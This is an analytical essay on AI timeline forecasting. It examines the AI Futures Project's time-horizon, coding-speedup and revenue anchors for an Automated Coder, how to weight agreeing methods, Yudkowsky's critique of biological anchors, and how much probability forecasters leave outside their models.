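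A forecaster combining such forecasts should first convert them to one target. If Samotsvety's median for its system is 2043 and that system would take another ten years to transform the economy, the implied median for TAI is 2053, and the rest of the distribution should shift later too. The delay is a guess, so a distribution for it would be more realistic than a single number. But without the conversion, the mixture's spread would include the difference in definitions as if it were uncertainty about the date, and would stay wide even if the forecasters agreed completely about how AI will develop.

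## A weighted forecast of 2026: time horizon, coding speedup and revenue

The AI Futures Project weights three estimates of the same target, the Automated Coder (AC), so it doesn't have to convert between definitions. An AC is an AI so good at coding that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates the effective compute an AC requires, using three measures of existing AI: the length of the tasks it can complete, how much it speeds up programmers, and how much revenue it brings the leading AI company.

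For each measure, a forecaster judges how fast it rises with effective compute and what value it will have when the AC arrives. These two judgments give a compute requirement. The project's model then forecasts effective compute, including the extra growth from AI's contribution to research, and finds when effective compute meets the requirement. The model repeats this for many sets of values to get a distribution of dates for each measure, then combines the three distributions as a mixture, using each author's weights. All the dates assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible.

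### Task length

The forecasters had used more than one method before. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research, and a supplement forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder in two ways. One extrapolated the length of tasks that AI could complete. The other estimated when AI would master a set of research engineering tasks, then added time for the gap between those tasks and real work. The authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their medians were somewhat later.

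The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) followed in December and put full coding automation three to five years later than the earlier model. Much of the difference came from lower expectations of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding.

At first, the new model's only anchor was METR's time horizon. METR gives AI systems software tasks and records how long each task takes a person. A system's 80% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows how much a forecast with one anchor can change in three months. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and lowered the horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one. His median went from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland shortened the doubling time to 4.5 months, and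 his median went from early 2032 to mid-2030.

A rough calculation estimates the separate effects of Kokotajlo's two changes. It assumes a starting horizon of two hours, a work-year of 2,000 hours and a constant doubling time. Reaching a three-year horizon then takes 11.6 doublings, or 64 months at the old rate. Lowering the requirement to one year saves 9 months on its own, shortening the doubling time alone saves 17, and doing both saves 24. The actual change was about 18 months, partly because the full model doesn't keep the doubling time constant.

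How the doubling time changes matters more than either of Kokotajlo's revisions. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, ten doublings take 26 months, compared with 40 at a constant four months each. Infinitely many of these shrinking doublings would take 40 months, so the horizon would become infinite at that point. Raising the requirement from one year to 100 years would then add 7 months, compared with 27 at the constant rate.

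The AI Futures Model represents this with a parameter called the doubling difficulty growth factor. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa reported in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* that this parameter alone could move the AC from 2028 to 2049. The range is wide partly because computation in the model grows more slowly after about 2030, so any doublings left by then take longer. Kwa thought the time horizon was too poorly defined to determine the parameter, and expected direct measures of speedup to give much tighter estimates.

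One of the model's developers doubted that, because there was very little evidence about how much AI was speeding up programmers or about the trend. The developer thought speedup might do only slightly better than the time horizon. Kwa and the developer agreed that speedup could plausibly become the better measure by the end of 2026.

Benchmark tasks are also tidier than real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the extrapolations with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts. Five months of data from one company can't establish a long-run trend, but if the gap keeps widening, an AI with a one-year horizon on METR's tasks will fall well short of an AC.

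### Coding speedup

A speedup of 1x means that AI makes no difference to programmers, so Lifland and colleagues extrapolate the excess over 1. If the excess doubles every T months, the time until the AC is

months = T × log₂((speedup needed − 1) / (speedup now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median values are a 2x speedup now, a doubling time of 5 months, and a 20x speedup for the AC. The excess over 1x has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026 gives May 2028.

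| Change to Kokotajlo's values | Months until AC | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4x now | 13 | September 2027 |
| 1.04x now | 44 | spring 2030 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 10 months | 42 | early 2030 |
| 32x needed | 25 | September 2028 |

The first two alternatives in the table are real estimates of the present speedup. An internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 gave an average of 4x. A METR study found 1.04x to 1.2x, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo also considered a private estimate of 1.7x for all AI research labor, which would imply a higher figure for coding alone.

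The doubling time comes mainly from Anthropic's surveys, in which the speedup rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The excess over 1x grew twelvefold, so it doubled about every two months. But the later survey concerned Mythos Preview, a model ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. The AI Futures Project corrects for this and gets 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months because he gives some weight to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, whose impression is that speedup grows more slowly.

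Employees probably overestimate how much AI speeds up their work. If they always exaggerate the excess (the speedup minus 1) by the same factor, the doubling time is still correct. The low starting figure is a bigger problem. It is the median for a group of about 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4x is a geometric mean from a different survey. If the earlier speedup was really 1.5x, the excess grew only sixfold, and the corrected doubling time is 4.9 months instead of 3.5.

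The 20x requirement is also a judgment. The full model's median is 32x, but the authors think the true figure is a little lower, because a company can use AI for coding tasks even where it is less efficient than a person. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that speeding up human programmers, by any amount, doesn't show that AI can work without them. The reply was that AI is gradually taking over more of the work, so the speedup is a fair indication of how close AI is to doing all of it.

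Kwa's simpler model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and assumes that people do whatever AI can't. If AI automates a share f of the work and does it very quickly, the speedup is 1 / (1 − f). A 20x speedup then means that people still do 5% of the work, and a company that dismissed them would have nobody to do it. The AI Futures Model avoids this because automation follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at 105% by default, so it passes 100% at a definite level of capability. Kwa calls the 105% somewhat arbitrary.

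### Two versions of the same curve

Kwa's model and Kokotajlo's extrapolation look different but rest on the same curve. In Kwa's model, the excess speedup is

1 / (1 − f) − 1 = f / (1 − f)

The right-hand side is the odds that AI can do a given piece of work. Kwa assumes that f follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of effective compute, so these odds grow exponentially when effective compute does. Kwa and Kokotajlo therefore use the same shape of curve with different rates.

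Kwa starts with software efficiency growing fivefold a year and computation 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. Going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. At that growth rate, the excess speedup doubles every 5 to 14 months, with a middle value of about 9, so Kokotajlo's 5 months is at the fast end. With the middle value and Kokotajlo's other inputs, the AC arrives in late 2029 instead of May 2028.

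Kwa's own median is 2032, but that is for 99% automation, which corresponds to a 100x speedup. In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, two parameters delay that date far more than the others: how much extra effective compute it takes to automate more work, and how quickly software improvements get harder to find. Both would have to be unfavorable to push the date past 2036.

Kwa also used this logistic curve to argue against the 2049 date. If AI automated at most 20% of the work at the start of 2025, a speedup of at most 1.25x, and the speedup a year later was 1.6x, then the amount above 1x doubled in 9.5 months or less. Kwa estimated that the AC would then arrive before about 2045, even with no acceleration in the time horizon. The developer corrected the 1.6x to 1.8x, which shortens the doubling time to about 7 months and strengthens Kwa's case. But both speedups are guesses, and the developer's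 main objection was that nobody had good enough data to know whether the logistic curve was right.

### Revenue

The revenue anchor uses an exponential curve fitted to the leading AI company's annualized revenue as a function of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. Revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecaster then guesses how much revenue the leading company will have when it first builds an AC.

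The model assumes that the index rises 15 points a year, so the fitted curve implies that revenue grows tenfold each year, as Anthropic's has for several years. The authors expect this growth to slow down soon, so their median forecasts are for five- to sevenfold growth a year. At those rates, revenue takes 14 to 17 months to grow tenfold instead of 12.

Fitting revenue to capability rather than to time lets the model account for how a slowdown in data center construction or faster research by AI would affect revenue. The model still leaves out other reasons for revenue to grow, such as a company using more of its computers to serve customers, or charging them more. Readers of the project's blog noted that some revenue comes from trial projects or from deals that suppliers finance, and that this revenue could keep growing while capability stood still. Competition could also hold revenue down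 while capability rises.

### The weights and the resulting dates

All three authors give speedup the most weight. They think it is clearer what speedup an AC would provide than what time horizon it would have or how much revenue it would bring. They also think the excess speedup grows more nearly exponentially with effective compute than the time horizon does. Kokotajlo's estimates illustrate the first reason. Raising the speedup requirement from 20x to 32x adds 3.5 months, while raising the time horizon requirement from one year back to three adds more than 6 months, even with a constant doubling time. The other two measures have the advantage that METR can test a time horizon more directly than anyone can measure speedup, and revenue is also easier to observe.

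A reader of the AI Futures Project's site quoted the weight on Kokotajlo's speedup anchor as 49.9%, leaving about half for time horizon and revenue together. That anchor alone gave a 10% chance of an AC by November 2026, 50% by October 2027 and 90% by May 2031. The median is seven months earlier than in the simple calculation because the excess speedup doubles faster in the full model as the AC gets closer.

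The authors' final forecasts, after each had adjusted the model's output, were as follows:

| Author | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Because Kokotajlo's three methods give nearly the same forecast, his weights hardly affect his median. The probability from his speedup anchor rises 40 percentage points in the 11 months before its median and another 40 in the 43 months after, so at the median it rises by perhaps 2 points a month. If two of the methods differ by 5 points at that date, moving 20 points of weight from one to the other changes the combined probability by 1 point and the median by about two weeks.

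In a hypothetical case, the time horizon and revenue anchors each have a quarter of the weight, and all three anchors start with the same distribution. If the doubling difficulty growth factor then moves the time horizon anchor's median to 2049, the combined median moves from October 2027 to about the middle of 2028, when the other two anchors reach 67%. A delay of more than 20 years in one anchor therefore delays the combined median by less than a year. The 90% date moves much further, from 2031 to some time after 2049, because the other two anchors can contribute at most 75 percentage points.

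### How much the agreement is worth

Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave basically the same answer and became slightly more confident in the forecast. If three methods give identical distributions, their mixture is that same distribution whatever the weights, so combining them doesn't by itself add confidence. A forecaster who narrows the distribution is treating the agreement as extra evidence, which is justified only if the methods could have disagreed.

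How much narrower depends on how far their errors go together. If each method's date has a standard deviation of s and every pair of methods has a correlation of ρ, the average of the three dates has a standard deviation of

s × √((1 + 2ρ) / 3)

If the errors were independent, this would be 42% smaller than s. With a correlation of 0.8, it would be only 7% smaller, so the forecaster would learn little more from three methods than from one.

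Nobody has measured the correlation, but there is reason to expect a high one, because all three methods rely on the same projections of computation, human labor and software progress, and on the same account of how AI speeds up research. The forecasters set each measure's current growth from recent trends, so they don't need to know exactly how fast effective compute is growing today. But if growth later slows or speeds up in a way the model doesn't predict, all three dates will be wrong in the same direction.

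The same people also chose the parameters for every method, and the data allowed a wide range of values. Kokotajlo could have used a doubling time of 3.5 months for speedup, which brings the simple calculation forward by six months. The authors could have used tenfold revenue growth instead of five- to sevenfold. These choices may be sensible, but each affects the results enough to create or remove an agreement to within a few months.

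The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its authors may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing values, though Lifland saw the output of the simple speedup model before setting his speedup parameters. Kokotajlo says he guessed his parameters without working out the dates they implied. That rules out deliberate matching, but someone who has forecast the same event for years can tell roughly which values imply a late date without calculating it.

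Kokotajlo's three methods give nearly the same dates, but his final median is more than two years earlier than Lifland's, and their 90% dates are 40 years apart. Adjustments outside the model explain part of that gap, but the date still seems to depend more on who sets the parameters than on which measure they extrapolate.

Kokotajlo also cites a fourth check, the pace of events compared with *AI 2027*. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised the figure to about 75% in July. The August update gives a range of 70% to 90%. If the scenario covers the 1.75 years from April 2025 to an AC at the start of 2027, a pace of p puts the real date at

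2025.25 + 1.75 / p

That is mid-2027 at 75%, and between March and October 2027 across the range. This check has the advantage that its predictions were published before the events. But coding speedup is one of the graded quantities, so the check isn't independent of the speedup anchor either.

### What changed by November 2026

The August model started the capabilities index at 161. At 15 points a year, the index would have reached about 165 in early November and about 179 by October 2027, the median date of Kokotajlo's speedup anchor. Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, more than seven months ahead of that path. The record covered about three quarters of the distance from 161 to 179 in three months. The model allows growth to speed up, so the level it requires for an AC is probably somewhat higher than 179. A single record can also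 overstate the trend, as the authors assumed with Mythos Preview.

METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing was a more serious test of the forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that the estimate implies AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise have been. Even Kokotajlo's August distribution, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup that large by November. His speedup anchor had half the weight, so it can't have given more than about 8% alone. The three methods had agreed on a date, but their underlying model underestimated how much AI would already be contributing, a quantity the authors had revised downward in December 2025.

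In response, the authors turned to a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They forecast it in several new ways:

| Method | Median or predicted date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in AI's research judgment, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
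| Growth in research speedup per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Shares of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |

The first method works like the Bayesian update of Cotra's anchors, except that it drops whole simulated futures instead of reducing an anchor's weight. Fewer than 4% of Kokotajlo's simulations had a speedup of 1.7 or more by November, so a forecast based on the remaining simulations depends on combinations of parameters that he considered unlikely. The forecast also depends on which evidence is included, and the date moves later when the simulations must also have a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026.

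All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Lifland's median had been around 2030, according to a post of his that thezvi quotes in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The new methods again give similar dates and share much of their evidence. METR's report influenced the authors more than any other source, and the task shares and employees' reports come from Anthropic. thezvi thinks the move toward earlier dates is correct but puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

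## How much weight to leave outside the models

All three of Kokotajlo's methods relied on the same model of AI research, so no choice of weights among them could have allowed for METR's finding in November 2026. A forecaster can prepare for such surprises only by reserving some probability for the case that every listed model is wrong. That probability also needs its own distribution of arrival dates, because AI could arrive sooner or later than the models predict.

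### Yudkowsky's case against the anchors

In his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that biological anchors deserve no weight. The essay is an imaginary dialogue with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others.

In his account, the arrival date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of that knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first. In 1988, Moravec projected that supercomputers would match his estimate of the brain's speed by 2010. They did so in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

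A biological anchor would help if we could use it to estimate how much computation a machine needs. Yudkowsky points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody expects AI to arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. We reject that comparison because we know brains and chips use energy very differently. They also use computation very differently, and comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because we understand it less well. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the argument with a Victorian scientist who notices that the Moon travels through space and predicts that space travel will begin in the year ships become as big as the Moon.

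If none of the anchors is informative, weighting them adds no information. The mixture may be wide enough to include the right answer, but only by luck.

Yudkowsky also expected researchers to find a method that needs less computation long before 2050, since they have strong reasons to look for one. Cotra's model includes algorithmic progress, but he thought this meant steady efficiency gains in the same method, whereas a new method might use computation differently. He calculated that her rate implies AI became about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. If so, researchers using 2006 techniques could have matched any 2021 AI system with 50 times as much computation, which he found absurd.

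Some readers answered that each algorithm works well only over a limited range of computation, and that researchers tend to find a better one once they have enough computation to go beyond that range. Astral Codex Ten quotes a test of chess programs. Modern algorithms could have won the 1995 computer championship with about one-fiftieth of the computation the winner used, but no practical amount of computation would bring the old algorithms up to 2015 standards. On this view, a smooth trend can continue through several changes of method. This still assumes that the trend will hold across very different algorithms, which one of the readers found suspicious.

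### Bounding the date

Karnofsky replied that Cotra's report doesn't assume that anyone will build TAI with the methods of 2020. It describes one expensive route, and by the time a developer can afford that route, someone may well have found a cheaper one. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees that TAI probably won't come from a single giant training run. He uses the report to judge which probabilities would be hard to defend:

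| TAI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathize with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 90% |

Cotra projects that by 2060 developers could afford to train models ten times the size of a brain on tasks where a single attempt takes an enormous amount of computation. They would also have had 40 years to solve other problems, such as collecting the right data. Karnofsky would therefore be mildly surprised if TAI had not arrived by then.

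This argument depends on the compute-heavy route working, which Yudkowsky doubted. He suspected that the exact design of GPT-3, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. His imaginary opponent objected that if this route might fail, the forecast could be too early, so he couldn't also call it predictably too late. Yudkowsky conceded that the objection had some merit and separated his two claims. He argued that the anchors provide very little information about the date, and that his own view of AI led him to expect an earlier date than Cotra did.

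The bound also gives only a latest plausible date. It is based on a training run that would almost certainly be large enough, so it can't show how soon someone might find a method that needs less compute. Karnofsky relied on other arguments for the early end of his range. He thought 15 years might be too short to assemble the data and training environments, and he saw no particular reason to expect a completely different approach in that time.

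### The evidence by 2026

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds no change of method since 2020 large enough to break the measured trends. The introduction of reasoning models in 2024 came closest. Developers have gone far beyond GPT-4 with neural networks, but they changed the design and training along the way, so nobody has run the exact test that Yudkowsky described. He mentioned mixture-of-experts designs only to illustrate what a technique that needs less compute might look like, and he did not expect them to succeed. They became one of the larger identified sources of efficiency gains. He was right, however, that new techniques would reduce compute requirements much faster than Cotra assumed.

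Alexander also credits Yudkowsky with the argument that Cotra's median would be too late whether deep learning succeeded early or researchers had until the 2050s to find something better. So far, events have matched the first case.

Yudkowsky called the critique clearly correct in retrospect in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a December 2025 LessWrong discussion. Another participant was not sure that Cotra's dates had aged worse than Yudkowsky's. In 2017 Yudkowsky had made an even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by 2030, and in December 2022 he had guessed that AGI would take surprisingly long from there. He answered that his main reply to Cotra had been that neither of them knew. That position is defensible, but nobody can score it as a forecast, and a funder deciding whether to prepare for AI within ten years still has to act on some probability.

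Early arrival would not contradict Karnofsky's claims about 2060 and 2100, but his upper limit of 50% for 2036 looks much worse. A forecaster who shares the AI Futures Project's expectations for 2027 would probably put the chance of TAI by 2036 well above 50%. So the evidence supports Karnofsky in using the anchors to estimate a latest plausible date, and Yudkowsky in objecting to their use for anything more precise.

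### The chance that the reasoning is flawed

The general argument for outside weight comes from work on catastrophic risks. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed. If the chance of the catastrophe is one in a thousand when the report is flawed, the overall probability is about one in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

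Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into its theory, its model and its calculations. For a compute-based forecast, the theory is that computation largely determines what AI can do, the model is the set of anchors and growth rates, and the calculations are in the spreadsheet. If, for illustration, the theory has a 90% chance of being adequate, the model has a 90% chance given the theory, and the calculations have a 95% chance, then the whole argument has a 77% chance. Three fairly reliable parts can therefore leave 23% for possibilities outside the models.

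Ord and colleagues cite audits that found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets in real-world use. But an error need not make a forecast useless. Cotra's figure for computation per dollar was too low by a factor of about nine, and correcting it moves the median in the worked example by only six years. Yudkowsky, however, objects to the theory, and if he is right, correcting the spreadsheet won't help.

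In 2021, Cotra told Filan that she thought the error from outside her model was smaller than the uncertainty inside it, where the possible compute requirements spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. But a wide range for one input doesn't protect against errors in the others. According to Alexander, her curve gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast made in early 2026, mainly because she underestimated how fast algorithms would improve.

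### Where the outside weight goes

If F(t) is the models' probability by year t, G(t) is the probability if all of them are wrong, and u is the outside weight, then outside weight changes the forecast for that year by

u × (G(t) − F(t))

Doubt about the argument raises the estimate if G is higher than F and lowers it if G is lower. For a probability of one in a billion, almost any alternative is higher, so doubt raises the estimate. Ord and colleagues note that doubt lowers an estimate very close to 100% for the same reason. For a probability near 50%, doubt alone doesn't favor either direction.

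Yudkowsky makes a related point, that a very spread-out forecast can still be very confident about some things. One of his characters insists that anyone unsure of an early forecast should move toward a later one, because a later forecast is more spread out and so less confident. Yudkowsky replies with an extremely spread-out forecast whose median is 50,000 years away. It implies about a 99% chance that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years.

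Cotra's 10% for "none of these" can only delay the forecast, because it doesn't cover an unforeseen method that needs much less computation. We can see how much this matters by treating Cotra's final curve as the models' forecast and adding a further 20% of outside weight. The "early" case spreads that 20% evenly from 2020 to 2040, the "late" case puts it all after 2100 or on "never", and the "spread out" case spreads it evenly from 2020 to 2120.

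| Placement of the 20% | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added weight | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 |
| Early | 16% | 58% | 82% | about 2045 |
| Late | 6% | 38% | 62% | between 2060 and 2073 |
| Spread out | 8% | 44% | 78% | about 2056 |

Placing the outside weight early rather than late moves the median by at least 15 years, even though the amount of weight is the same. Placing it early also doubles the probability by 2030. Spreading the weight out barely changes the forecast, because the added distribution happens to resemble Cotra's own. Readers therefore learn very little from a forecaster who assigns 20% to unknown possibilities without giving them dates.

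The late case assumes that the models are wrong about existing methods. If the models are right, the possibility that someone discovers a different method after 2100 can't make the forecast later, because the earliest success sets the date.

Recent forecasts leave less room for earlier dates, so when the predicted date is only a year away, factors we haven't thought of usually mean a later one. Kokotajlo's August 2026 median was November 2027. Placing a 20% outside weight entirely before that date would bring the median forward by only about three months, while placing it entirely after April 2030 would delay the median by up to nine months. The 90% date would also no longer fall in 2030, because the model could then supply at most 80% of the probability.

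### How forecasters adjust in practice

Few forecasters state how much weight they leave outside the models. Most adjust the model's output to get an all-things-considered forecast, which is their final view after allowing for what the model leaves out.

The model behind *AI 2027* gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly more demanding than the Automated Coder. Lifland held a later median of 2030 to allow for unknown errors. In the AI Futures Project's mid-2026 update, he wrote that 2030 now looked closer to the truth. He again set his forecast later than the new model's, but by less, because he and his colleagues had tested that model more thoroughly. He also thought a shortage of good training data might slow progress slightly more than the model allows.

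His assessment of the earlier adjustment was also a forecast, since nobody had yet built a superhuman coder. By November, he and his colleagues expected AI to surpass human researchers in 2027. If they were right, December 2028 would be the better of the two dates.

Halstead thought the mid-2026 model was too confident. It gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and Halstead reduced these to 60% and 80%. Several of the reasons Halstead listed were, however, reasons to raise the probabilities. Early results suggested that Anthropic's Opus 5 could match human experts in judging which research to pursue, and Halstead expected more investment in AI than the model assumed. Halstead's reasons to lower them were that unreliable or misaligned AI might hold up progress, and "unknown unknowns".

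If a forecaster lowers the models' probability that an event happens by some date from F to P, the weight outside the models must be at least 1 − P/F. It is exactly 1 − P/F if the event can't happen by that date when the models are wrong.

| Forecaster and event | Starting probability | Final probability | Minimum outside weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halstead, Automated Coder by January 2030 | 70% | 60% | 14% |
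| Karnofsky, TAI by 2060 | 60% to 65% | 50% | 17% to 23% |
| Superforecasters, TAI by 2070 | 35% | 3.75% | 89% |

Halstead's two changes fit an outside weight of 20% with a distribution that reaches 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2035. Karnofsky's starting probability is the figure he would normally attach to being "mildly surprised" if something didn't happen, not a model's output. The superforecasters' two figures are the model result and the survey answer that Hadshar compared; the superforecasters never adjusted Cotra's model. These figures are consistent only if the superforecasters would give the rest of Cotra's model, including the anchors, at most 11% of the weight.

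Kokotajlo left almost no weight outside his models. He narrowed his forecast slightly because his three methods agreed, and moved it one month earlier to account for the pace of events compared with *AI 2027*.

### Correction or prior opinion

An adjustment corrects a model if it allows for something the model leaves out. For example, the model leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up hardware production, so Halstead capped the time from an Automated Coder to AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. In each simulation, the cap was two years, five years, ten years or none, with equal probability. To allow for unexpected delays, Halstead also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the simulations. Other people can dispute those numbers, or remove the cap if a later model includes hardware production.

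Karnofsky's reduction from 60–65% to 50% is different because it rests on his view that claims about TAI carry a burden of proof, which amounts to giving weight to a prior opinion that such events are unlikely. That can be reasonable, since a prior opinion may reflect evidence that no model includes, but there is a risk of counting the opinion twice. A forecaster who expects AI around 2030 may choose parameters that give roughly 2030, then also adjust the model's result toward 2030.

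Kokotajlo has said that he went through Cotra's spreadsheet, changed each input to what he thought was right, and got a median of about 2030. Someone asked why, if the same method could give 2030 or 2050, he didn't admit that the intuition came first. Kokotajlo replied that he thought working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he accepted that people tend to fit models to their intuitions. Without a record of what he expected beforehand, outsiders can't tell how much the model changed his intuitions and how much his intuitions shaped his inputs.

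Forecasters could keep such a record by writing down their own median before running the model, then the model's output, then the size of each adjustment and the reason for it. A single forecast still wouldn't separate the two explanations. If someone's prior median is 2032, the model gives 2028, and the final forecast is 2030, the two added years could be a correction for missing delays or a move halfway back to the prior. If a revised model then gives 2034, the same two-year correction leads to 2036, while moving halfway back to the prior leads to 2033. A forecaster whose adjustments change direction whenever the model's date passes the prior is probably pulling the forecast toward the prior, unless the recorded reasons have changed too.

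The record should also include short-term predictions, such as next year's benchmark scores or revenue, with separate probabilities from the model and the adjusted forecast. Yudkowsky asked for something similar when he wrote that anyone who can time AGI should also be able to predict much of what happens before it. If the adjusted forecasts repeatedly score better than the model's, the adjustments add information, whatever their source.

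A forecaster can test the outside weight in the same way, provided it comes with predictions. Kokotajlo's August model gave less than a 4% chance to AI speeding up research as much as METR's November estimate implied. Suppose he had also put 20% on the model being wrong, and had given that speedup a 20% chance in that case. By Bayes' rule, METR's result would have raised the outside weight from 20% to about 56%. If he had reserved the same 20% without any predictions, he could not have calculated how far to raise it.
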